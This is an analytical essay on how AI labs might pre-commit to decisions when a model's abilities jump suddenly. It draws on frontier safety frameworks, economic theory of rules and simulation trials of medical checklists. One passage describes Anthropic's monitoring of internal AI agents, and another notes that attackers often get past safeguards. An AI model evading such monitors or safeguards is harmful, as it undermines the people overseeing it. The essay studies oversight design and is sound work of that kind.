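# Pre-committed decision protocols for AI labs facing sudden capability jumps

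## What labs have promised in advance, and what a sudden capability jump would demand

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for, and respond to, severe risks from its most capable AI models. Most frameworks cover a few large dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and models that speed up AI development by automating research. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit, introduced the idea in 2023, and its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first pilot to September of that year. Sixteen companies promised to publish a framework at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

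Labs first published their frameworks voluntarily. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

A protocol here means any written instruction, made in advance, on who does what when a particular observation or finding, called the trigger, occurs. A framework is one kind of protocol. The alternative to a protocol is discretion, which means deciding on the merits at the time, without a binding prior instruction. Real frameworks combine protocol and discretion. For example, Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because they leave it flexibility while the science of risk assessment is young, and xAI lists numerical thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

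### From a test result to a required action

Most frameworks rely on if-then commitments, promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y before going further". X is a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the company has promised stronger measures. One example is finding and exploiting unknown software flaws unaided. Y is usually a set of safeguards to reduce the risk from the model: security for its weights (the learned numbers that make it work, which a thief could copy), limits on access, and monitoring. Sometimes Y is a halt. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight.

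The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a commitment on biological and chemical weapons. Staff write a threat model, which describes how an AI model could contribute to severe harm, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approves it. The threat model leads to a threshold called High, which an AI model reaches if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered them. Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do in that field. Companies do this with expert-written question sets, for example, or with uplift trials, which compare how far novices get with and without the model.

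If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI may keep developing it under suitable security controls but may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The next threshold, Critical, covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the engineering cycle of a biological threat through connected equipment with no human involved. At Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

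In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models after internal tests failed to rule out that the models could help someone build a biological weapon, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The companies acted without proof that the models could do this. This trigger is looser than the wording of most thresholds suggests. It is also quicker, because a company that waits for proof of danger must finish its tests first. Bengio and colleagues also report that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still get past the safeguards about half the time.

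### What makes a jump sudden

A sudden capability jump is a rise in a model's abilities that is larger or earlier than its developer had planned for and leaves the developer days or weeks to respond. A modest gain that arrives six months early may qualify, but a large gain that the developer foresaw and built safeguards for does not.

A model's abilities can surprise its developers because they do not program each one directly. Training has two main stages: pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for completed tasks. Developers choose the data, the rewards and the amount of computing power, and they find out what the model can do by testing it after training or testing copies saved along the way. Bengio and colleagues note that it is still uncertain how particular data and training dynamics produce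 new abilities in large models.

Testing also takes time, and hurried tests tend to underestimate a model's ability, since a model can fail a task merely because the tester prompted it badly or gave it too few tools. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's survey address how to draw out a model's full ability. Outside review is slower still. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, which is longer than a company facing a sudden jump would have. The team reviewed performance data, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

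Meanwhile, the company may already be using the model internally. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, but *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model had already helped the company's engineers complete otherwise infeasible software migrations during prerelease testing. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it uses its most capable models extensively for internal research and engineering, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

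IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers monitoring data that Anthropic released in September. The company analysed more than a billion decisions that its AI agents made in August 2026, and its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system checks the agents' finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a human reviewer. A promise that applies only to release covers none of this activity. Outsiders mostly learn about the internal period later, from the system card, the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safety decisions.

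### How fast plans went out of date in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, up from the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The new score was above the pre-Astra trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. That trend was already steep. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began growing 90% faster in April 2024.

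| Model | Date | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | November 2025 | 154 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 161 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 174 |

The June score, which the news site ProPakistani reported as a record at the time, best illustrates the point about planning. Anthropic's models gained 13 points in about five months, after a rise of only 7 points in the seven months from Gemini 3 Pro to Fable 5. A safety team that had scheduled its next safeguards based on the earlier pace would have been several months behind.

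This evidence has limits. Bogaart and colleagues call Fable's score "just one data point", and Epoch changed its scoring method in the same month, though this moved strong models' scores by only about a point on average. The index also measures performance on benchmarks rather than on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave the two top-scoring models real tasks from Epoch's office, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

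Anthropic also estimated that its AI, Claude, led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. It then graded them on a scale that runs from no AI involvement to an AI working entirely alone. "Leads" is one step below the top and means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. No category reached the top step, and over 90% of the work was at least collaborative, as IT之家 reported. Claude did the grading, with one instance studying how staff carried out each task and another assigning the level, so the exact percentage is less certain than the increase. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to track such figures, according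 to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

After eleven weeks of work, the METR team independently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and found that growth in computing power did not explain the change. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica explains that the speedup estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and falling to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Readers also cannot check most of the assessment, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative.

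After METR published, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread opened in 2024. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time boost a year later, and AI assistance had little to do with it. METR's team partly agrees, since it thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025.

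Whatever the cause, the speed-up came earlier than Anthropic had expected. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an earlier company estimate that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity boost roughly ten times the one Anthropic was then seeing. The post disputes this, and its own guess is that the pace would double once AI sped up researchers' work about fivefold. If METR's central estimate is right, the company's forecast was badly off, and that kind of error turns steady progress into a sudden jump.

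### Three older kinds of protocol

AI companies have used their frameworks for only about three years. Medicine, emergency response and the armed forces have much longer experience of whether people follow instructions written in advance.

A surgical checklist is a short list of checks that an operating team reads aloud at set points, such as just before the first incision. A crisis checklist is for emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest during an operation. These checklists are a fair comparison for AI labs' protocols because confident experts must interrupt their work for a written prompt, and hospitals can measure patient outcomes with and without them.

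The incident command system is a standard way to organise an emergency response, with fixed roles, one chain of command and a plan that leaders update at set intervals. Fire services and other agencies use it for emergencies whose course they cannot predict. An AI company faces the same problem when its model gains an ability the company did not plan for.

Rules of engagement are orders that specify when, against whom and to what extent military personnel may use force. A soldier at a checkpoint, like a lab executive with an ambiguous test result, must judge from partial evidence whether a written condition has been met. Either may do serious harm by acting or by holding back.

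None of the three is an exact match. A surgical team may go through its checklist several times a day, but an AI company may reach its highest threshold once, with staff who have never been through it.

### Four questions to ask of any protocol

A protocol will guide a lab only if its trigger fires in time, its instructions fit the case, someone with authority acts on them, and the lab accepts what it gives up by following them.

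Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell in time whether a threshold has been crossed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases a threshold in the company's July 2026 policy as overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI automation as a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report expressed less certainty, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR derived a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15, sixteen weeks earlier, had been low, but that those models had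 plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. By then Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought it had already done so. The cause of the speed-up is also disputed, which matters because under this rule a doubling counts only if AI plausibly produced it.

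A lab's instructions may not cover dangers their writers didn't anticipate. According to METR's tabulation, Meta's framework in December 2025 covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, so a sudden gain in automating AI research would not have crossed any of its thresholds. Instructions that cover the right danger can still be too vague to help much. Amazon's development team is to "apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a critical threshold, which is useful only if someone knows what those safeguards are and can have them ready within days.

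At an AI company, the tester who sees a worrying result can seldom stop a training run. The tester has to report the finding, and an executive has to believe it and then halt or restrict the model. All twelve policies contain some provision for oversight, but METR describes these provisions as intentions, and testers can't tell from an intention to set up oversight whom they should call.

A company that keeps its promise to hold back a finished model loses sales to competitors. Once a model leads a quarter of the company's research, restricting its internal use also slows the company's own work, so the promise becomes harder to keep as the ability that triggers it grows. A company that finds the promise too hard to keep can instead change its policy, because all twelve policies include a procedure for doing so.

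## Theory: why deciding in advance should help, and when it should fail

People depart from their plans for two reasons. Sometimes they want something different when the moment comes. Economists and philosophers who study this problem call the remedy precommitment. At other times people still want the same thing but forget, hesitate or miss the chance. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on whether a simple if-then plan prevents these lapses. An AI lab facing a sudden capability jump could fail in either way.

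### Binding a later self

*Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, by the economist Schelling (1982), begins with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale, and the ship's blacksmith is coming to seal the wound with a hot iron. Ahab knows what an open wound will do to him, but he still begs the sailors holding him to let him go. They ignore him, and he later bears them no grudge.

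Schelling focuses on choices where a person's preferences when acting differ from their earlier ones, and where the person would have settled the matter earlier if they could. He distinguishes these from ordinary changes of mood. Two hotel guests might both expect to want to watch the late film. One asks for a room with a television in order to satisfy that later preference. The other asks for a room without one in order to defeat it, and only this guest has a use for a binding rule.

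Lab executives may sometimes be in that guest's position. In a quiet month they want to hold back a dangerous model, but they may want to release it when it is finished and a rival has just released its own. Schelling's list of states that distort judgement includes panic and anger, but also absorption in a puzzle and exhilaration after success. The last two are more likely in a lab that has just had a breakthrough.

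The comparison is imperfect because Ahab learned nothing new between losing his leg and begging for release, whereas executives in a capability jump will have learned a good deal, perhaps including things nobody considered when the protocol was written. Their wish to depart from the protocol may come from temptation or from better information, and they may not be able to tell which. Schelling also concedes that the earlier self is not a neutral judge. He writes about getting out of bed only when he is awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed "goes unrepresented". Likewise, people who draft a protocol before there is a finished model to sell may give too little weight to what the company will lose by following it.

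Precommitment also needs somebody to enforce it. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. The philosopher Jon Elster points out in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that he also put wax in the rowers' ears, so the men who held him to his decision never heard the song. In a company, the enforcer would be a person or body that can refuse the chief executive's order and gains nothing from a release.

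### Why a good plan gets abandoned

In the later article *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, Elster (2003) distinguishes nonstrategic from strategic precommitment. Ulysses's precommitment was nonstrategic because he was guarding against himself. Strategic precommitment is meant to change what other people do, and can be worthwhile even for a decision-maker who never loses self-control.

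*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the standard account of why deciding in advance should help. Suppose a government does not want houses on a flood plain. Its best plan is to announce that it will never build flood defences there, so that nobody moves in. But once people have built houses, its best course is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build there anyway, and the government ends up building the defences.

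The mathematics of the two-period case is short. Call the government's policies in the two periods π₁ and π₂, the public's decisions x₁ and x₂, and the social objective S. In the second period x₁ has already happened, so a government using discretion treats it as fixed and chooses π₂ to satisfy

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

The best plan made at the start satisfies a longer condition:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

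The extra term is the effect of the expected later policy on earlier behaviour. Unless that term is zero, the plan that was best at the start is no longer best when the second period arrives, and the government drops it. Kydland and Prescott stress that this happens even when the policymaker weighs the whole future correctly at every step, and that the result is worse than a rule would have given.

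This answered an old objection to rules. Until 1977, discretion looked at least as good as any rule, because a policymaker with discretion could always do what the rule would have required (Fischer 1988).

The flood plain problem can also arise in an AI lab. If product teams expect management to grant an exception once a model is finished and customers are waiting, they will schedule launches without leaving time for safeguards. By the launch date, an exception may then be the least bad choice. A credible promise to hold the model back would have led them to start on the safeguards months earlier. Much of a protocol's value may therefore come before any trigger occurs, and judging it only by what happens in a crisis would miss that value.

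Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough for everyone to see when a policymaker departs from them. Simple rules need not be rigid. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule may set different responses for different circumstances, as an if-then commitment does. Kydland and Prescott also suggested making rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations", for instance by having new rules take effect only after a two-year delay. The emergency exception is a problem for AI labs because a sudden capability jump is an emergency, so a lab with such an exception could suspend its rules in exactly the case they were written for.

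### Evidence on if-then plans

Psychologists distinguish a goal ("I intend to exercise") from an if-then plan, or implementation intention, which ties a response to a cue ("if it is seven o'clock on Monday, then I will go for a run"). Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer, in *Goal Implementation*, describe two mechanisms. Naming the cue makes people quicker to notice it, and tying a response to it lets them act without deliberating again.

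*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 tests with over 8,000 participants. People who added a plan to their goal did 0.65 standard deviations better than people with only a goal. If results are normally distributed, the average planner did better than about 74% of the people with only a goal. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) covers 642 tests and reports effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The effects were larger when plans had an explicit if-then form, when people cared strongly about the goal, and when they had rehearsed the plan.

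Most of the tasks were personal and modest. In one study that Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer describe, 64% of women who had planned when and where to do a breast self-examination did one, against 14% of a control group. In another, where people had only a short period in which to act, 70% of planners acted in time, against 33% of people with only a goal. The second result is more relevant to labs, which risk missing a brief opportunity to act during a capability jump. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer also suggest that emergency doctors, soldiers and police officers could benefit from such planning, but they report no trial of this.

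If-then plans work only for people who still hold the goal, and they did little for participants whose commitment was weak. The 0.65 is therefore evidence only about a company whose leaders still want to pause, but where someone forgets to raise the alarm or spends three days wondering whether to.

Plans can also do harm. In an experiment reported by Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer, participants listened to a story and had to respond to every five-letter word. Some made plans for two of the words, "Laura" and "mouse", which made up half of the correct answers. They caught those two words more often than other participants did but missed more of the rest. In a second experiment, participants looked for the shortest route through mazes, and some planned to press a button whenever a green arrow appeared. The arrow marked a real shortcut only 30% of the time. Those with the plan were slower to give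 it up, though the difference disappeared once the experimenter told them outright that they were failing. Similarly, a lab whose testers have a list of dangerous abilities to look for may be slower to notice one that isn't on it. A lab with a faulty protocol may need an outsider to point that out.

Labs decide in groups, and a few experiments have tested advance plans in groups. Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer (2020), in *How can we master the 2020 Coronavirus pandemic?*, review several with teams of three students. In one, each student held different facts, and a team could find the best option only by pooling them. Half of the teams planned to review the advantages of the rejected options again when they picked up the decision sheet. The others resolved to do the same review but did not specify when. Teams that specified when solved 5 of 42 cases, and the others solved none, so the plan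 helped, but teams that used it still got 88% of cases wrong.

In two further experiments, 39 and 46 teams invested in a building project whose prospects steadily worsened. Some teams had planned to judge the project, whenever they were about to invest, as neutral observers with no responsibility for earlier decisions. They cut their investment or held it steady after the bad news. Teams without the plan increased theirs, even in the first experiment, where they had also resolved to judge as neutral observers but had not tied this to the moment of investing. The students with the plan had decided only how to approach the decision, not how much to invest. A lab could similarly require, for example, that someone who did not work on a model review it before its release.

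### Rules, standards and gaps

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) examines when lawmakers should settle the content of a law in advance and when they should leave it to the courts. Lawmakers can write a rule that bans the release of named chemicals into the water supply, or a standard that bans the release of "hazardous substances" and lets a court decide afterwards which substances count. A rule takes more work to write because somebody has to do the research in advance, while a standard takes more work to apply because somebody has to do the research for each case. Rules therefore save work when similar cases come up often.

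By that measure, labs should leave a lot open, because a company may cross its highest threshold only once and would waste much of the effort of planning for dangers that never appear. But a court can take months to decide what counted as hazardous, while a lab in a capability jump has days. Nobody can work out how to secure a model's weights against a foreign intelligence service, and then do it, within a week. Lack of time is a better reason than frequency to settle the content early, especially for measures that take the longest to build. Amazon's promise to "apply appropriate safeguards" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and it leaves all of that work until after the trigger.

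Rules written in advance can be more sensitive to context than standards, although many people assume the opposite because a judge applying a standard can consider everything. Kaplow (1997) argues in *General Characteristics of Rules* that considering everything would require almost unlimited effort from the judge, and that tax codes and safety regulations are often far more sensitive to context than a jury's answer to an open question would be. Executives deciding under pressure are unlikely to consider more factors than a team could while drafting a careful protocol over several months.

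Even careful authors leave gaps, though, and economists have studied them in contracts. A power plant that signs a long contract with a neighbouring coal mine wants pure coal, but coal can contain so many impurities that the contract cannot define "pure" for every case. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts And Renegotiation*, add that even when both sides know what has happened, they may be unable to describe it precisely enough for a court to check. A lab has the same difficulty when its threshold depends on a cause that outsiders cannot confirm, as with the disputed speed-up of Anthropic's research.

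Parties can make up for some of this by agreeing in advance how they will revise the terms as they learn more. For a lab, that means deciding who will have authority over cases the protocol does not cover. A protocol that names this person is still useful in a case nobody imagined. Frydlinger and Hart (2024) instead propose writing guiding principles into the contract to help the parties deal with its gaps. A lab might adopt the principle of preferring whichever option it can reverse.

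Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged the theory behind this. They argued that parties who cannot describe future events can still write a good contract if they can foresee what each outcome would be worth to them. According to an essay on VoxEU, their argument changed the direction of Hart's research. Hart and Moore (1999) responded in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* with a model meant to give the theory a rigorous basis. Maskin and Tirole's argument seems to apply less to AI labs, which often cannot say what an unfamiliar ability would be worth or how much harm it could do.

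However, revision conflicts with precommitment. A procedure for fixing an unsuitable protocol also lets a company drop one that has become burdensome, and companies have rewritten their own rules. A lab could keep revision possible, as Hart and Moore would, but slow, as Kydland and Prescott would. It could let executives tighten a restriction immediately but require outside consent or a waiting period before they loosen one.

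### Experts, improvisation and plans that only reassure

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders and found that they seldom compared options when deciding what to do. As he explains in *Sources of Power* (1998), they would recognise a fire as a familiar type, think of the usual response, imagine carrying it out, and act unless they foresaw a problem. In one case, a lieutenant was spraying water on what looked like a small kitchen fire. The room was too hot and too quiet, and the water had little effect. He ordered his crew out without knowing why, and the floor then collapsed into a basement fire they hadn't known about. If he had been following a checklist for kitchen fires, he would probably have kept them in the room.

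This is a good argument for discretion where experts have had practice. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded together in 2009 that it is reliable only in regular environments where people have had many chances to learn from feedback. Nobody has had those chances with sudden capability jumps. An experienced researcher may well sense that a test result looks odd, and a lab should make it easy to say so, but they have no past cases from which to judge whether it is safe to proceed.

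Improvisation can also fail because other people don't understand it. On August 5, 1949, a fire in Mann Gulch, Montana, forced a crew of sixteen men to flee up a steep grass slope. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, lit a second fire in front of them, lay down in the ground it had burned, and called to the others to join him. None did. Dodge survived, two others got over the ridge, and thirteen died. The organisational theorist Karl Weick argued in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993) that the men had expected a routine fire, and that when it stopped making sense and their foreman's orders looked insane, they no longer acted as a crew.

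The Mann Gulch fire offers evidence both for and against deciding in advance. Dodge had no written instruction to light an escape fire, so strict obedience to a protocol would have killed him too. But his men might have followed him if they had practised the technique, or had trained together enough to trust a strange order. Weick recommends improvisation, but also that each member know everyone's role well enough to rebuild the team if it breaks up. Protocols and drills can teach those roles, but someone would still have to think of a solution like the escape fire.

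In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating the areas around nuclear power stations and recovering from nuclear war. He called them fantasy documents, because nobody had ever done what they described and the planners had little basis for thinking that anyone could. The plans persuaded regulators and the public that somebody was in control. Clarke's argument doesn't depend on bad faith, since planners can convince themselves too. It suggests checking whether the people named in any AI framework have ever carried out its steps, even in a drill.

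### A worked example

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how a rule can be right for one danger and wrong for another.

Suppose 10% of new models at some level of ability are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones. Releasing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as a delay does, and a delay entirely prevents the harm from release. Delaying is then better than releasing whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 20, or 5%.

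Of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 180 of the 900 safe ones. So 80 of the 260 flagged models (31%) are dangerous, compared with 20 of the 740 that pass (2.7%). The lab should delay if the test flags the model and proceed if the model passes.

Now suppose that managers under pressure discount the harm eightfold, so that it seems only 2.5 times as bad as a delay. They will delay only if the chance of danger is above 40%. A positive result puts the chance at 31%, so they ignore it. A binding rule to delay after a positive result corrects this mistake, but it helps only if the distortion is large. Managers who discounted the harm sixfold would still delay at 31%, even without the rule.

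If the capability is new, the test may be much less accurate. Suppose it catches only 30% of dangerous models and still flags 20% of safe ones. Then 70 dangerous models and 720 safe ones pass, so 8.9% of the models that pass are dangerous. That is above 5%, so the rule "proceed if negative" is now wrong.

| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Result | Chance the model is dangerous | Best choice | Managers under pressure |
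|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Positive | 31% | Delay | Proceed |
| 80% | Negative | 2.7% | Proceed | Proceed |
| 30% | Positive | 14% | Delay | Proceed |
| 30% | Negative | 8.9% | Delay | Proceed |

If the loss from one delay is 1 unit, the average loss per model is 2 units when the lab releases every model and 1 unit when it delays every model. Following the good test gives an average loss of 0.66, less than either. Following the weak test gives 1.61, so the lab would do better to ignore that test and always delay. With these numbers, "proceed if negative" is correct only if the test catches at least 62% of dangerous models.

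Leaving the decision to managers protects the lab from the weak test only if they know the test is weak and can resist the pressure to proceed. Managers who discount the harm eightfold release the model whatever the result. A better rule would require the lab to delay release unless it has evidence that the test works for the ability in question. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did something close to this in 2025, when they added protections because they could not rule out danger.

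### Predictions

These arguments lead to predictions that evidence from hospitals, fire services, armed forces and AI companies can test.

- Protocols should help most when the emergency is one that their authors foresaw and the team knows what to do but leaves steps out under stress. Simulator experiments can measure this directly.
- The benefit should shrink when something happens that is not on the list, and if the word experiment carries over, teams with a protocol may notice it later than teams without one.
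- In unfamiliar emergencies, instructions about who decides, who must be told and when to review the plan should hold up better than instructions about what to decide.
- A protocol that people have never rehearsed, or that managers have imposed on staff who see no point in it, should have little effect even if the text is excellent.
- If a trigger depends on judgement, discretion returns at that point. People with the same orders and the same evidence should then disagree about whether the condition has been met, and those under the most pressure should lean towards whatever relieves it.
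- Organisations should keep cheap promises and revise expensive ones, unless somebody outside can stop them.

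## Simulated emergencies: teams with and without written protocols

A protocol is easiest to test in a simulator, because researchers can stage the same emergency for many teams and give only some of them written instructions. Most of these experiments come from medicine. Typically, a team treats a manikin while a screen shows its failing vital signs, and reviewers later watch the video and count the necessary steps the team carried out.

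### Crisis checklists

The best-known trial appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013. Seventeen operating teams from three hospitals went through 106 simulated crises, including severe allergic reactions, air in the bloodstream and heavy bleeding, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Each team managed half of its crises from memory and the other half with a set of crisis checklists. The teams missed 23% of the life-saving steps when working from memory and 6% when using the checklists, and every team did better with the checklists. Of the participants, 97% said they would want the team to use the checklist if they were the patient.

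Hoffman's *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events* explains that the investigators used mock surgeons because few surgeons volunteered. The trial therefore offers little evidence on whether a nurse holding a checklist could get a real surgeon to stop and listen. A tester at an AI company may have the same difficulty getting an executive to do so.

*Medical crisis checklists in the emergency department* (Dryver, Forberg and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations run in the resuscitation rooms of four Swedish hospitals, with whichever staff were on shift. Forty-one teams took part in 76 simulations of eight emergencies, including septic shock and two kinds of poisoning. In half the simulations, a large screen showed a checklist for the emergency. The median team completed 39% of the appropriate treatments without a checklist and 86% with one. Staff did something dangerous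 or inappropriate 15 times, 14 of them without a checklist.

Forgetfulness explains only part of that gap. The doctor ordered the standard first treatment in all but three simulations, but the scenarios were designed so that the team would also need second- and third-line treatments, which staff rarely give. Teams without a checklist added almost no treatments after the first ten minutes. Two thirds of them consulted pocketbooks or the internet, but this did not significantly narrow the gap. The checklist gave each drug's dose and where that department kept it. So a protocol can give people under pressure knowledge they don't have, as well as remind them of what they know. For an AI company, that would mean writing down how to cut off internal access to a model and who holds the permissions.

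Dryver and colleagues address the objection that it is circular to give a team a list and then count how many items it completes. They argue that the result could have gone the other way, because teams might have known the steps already or found the list useless in practice. That is a fair answer, but the count still assumes that the list is right. Emergency doctors could write their lists from established treatments for known conditions, while AI companies have much less to go on. Completing 86% of the steps in a mistaken protocol would not make a lab safer.

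Most other trials also found that cognitive aids, such as checklists, flowcharts and emergency manuals, help teams. A 2023 review pooled 13 randomised trials and found that teams missed 43% of care steps without an aid and 11% with one. Aids had no consistent effect on how quickly teams gave the first treatment or finished the last.

The benefit is smaller when staff already know the emergency well. *Evaluation of anesthesiology residents in the diagnosis and control of malignant hyperthermia* (2025) tested 15 pairs of trainee anaesthetists on a rare, dangerous reaction to anaesthetic drugs. Pairs with a poster or an app scored higher, but pairs without either still earned 81% of the available points, and no pair left out an essential step.

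### When nobody opens the checklist

For the Swedish teams, the diagnosis was obvious from the start, the investigator chose the checklist, and a nurse or medical secretary had the job of working through it. In other trials, teams had to recognise that they needed a checklist, find the right one and work through it themselves, and they often didn't.

In *Impact of Critical Event Checklists on Anaesthetist Performance* (2019), Siddiqui, Ng and colleagues put 25 senior trainees through 78 simulated paediatric emergencies. All the trainees had been introduced to the checklists through a lecture or an online course, but they used one in only 18% of the simulations. Neither the type of introduction nor a printed binder placed in plain view made a significant difference.

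Checklist use depended on the kind of problem. When the emergency had a specific diagnosis, such as a severe allergic reaction, trainees used a checklist in 13 of 29 simulations. When the problem was unexplained, such as low oxygen, they used one in 1 of 49, although the set included checklists for such problems. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that trainees used a checklist only once they were confident they knew what was wrong.

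This is a problem for most AI frameworks, which list dangers by type, as a diagnosis-based checklist does. The first sign of a sudden capability jump may instead be an unexplained symptom, like low oxygen. For example, a model might score far above the trend on several tests at once, or an engineer might notice it finishing work it shouldn't have been able to do. Staff could spend days trying to explain this before anyone thought to open the protocol. A lab could reduce that risk by making unexplained results a trigger for the protocol and assigning one person to open it when they occur.

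A larger German trial, *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids* (Sellmann, Alchab and colleagues, 2022), studied 80 teams of physicians, mostly trainees, in 240 simulated heart emergencies. Half of the teams received a folder of ten aids just before they began, but they left it unused in 41 of their 120 scenarios. Overall, teams with the folder had an error rate 9 percentage points lower than teams without it. Where they used the correct aid, the rate was 17 points lower. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that teams lost nearly half of the possible benefit by not using the correct aid. The true loss may be smaller, since the teams that used it may have been better organised to begin with.

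In five scenarios, teams chose the wrong aid, usually because they had misread the heart rhythm, and did worse than teams with no aid. But the scoring rules gave zero points to any team that used the wrong aid, so the trial did not measure how much harm the mistake would do. The mistake is common in some settings. Siddiqui and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which 26% of paediatric trainees gave the wrong treatment after following the wrong flowchart, and another in which a quarter of teams picked the wrong checklist.

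The second of those experiments took place in a simulated day-surgery unit. *The impact of critical event checklists on medical management and teamwork* (Everett, Morgan and colleagues, 2016) reports 56 simulations, divided between a first session and a second several months later. Checklists made no significant difference in the first session. In the second, teams without checklists performed much worse than before, while teams with them performed about the same.

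| Trial | Steps completed without an aid | Steps completed with an aid available |
|---|---|---|
| Operating teams, 2013 | 77% | 94% |
| Dryver and colleagues | 39% | 86% |
| Sellmann and colleagues | 40% | 49% |
| Everett and colleagues, first session | 56% | 62% |
| Everett and colleagues, months later | 36% | 60% |

The trials scored steps differently, so the gaps between columns are more informative than the scores themselves. Everett and colleagues concluded that the checklists did not improve management or teamwork. The later difference could be partly luck because there were so few simulations. If it is real, it suggests that a written protocol is most useful once memories of training have faded. That would usually be the case at AI companies, because long periods may pass between the events their protocols cover.

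People have several reasons for not using an aid. *Getting ON-TRAC, a team-centred design study of a reflexivity aid* (2025) mentions the fear of looking unprofessional and other unwanted effects, such as distraction and fixation on the wrong problem. Use is also low outside simulators. Almoite-Eeles and Foran, in *Barriers to and facilitators of using cognitive aids in perioperative emergencies*, found that it remained low in hospitals even where staff had the aids.

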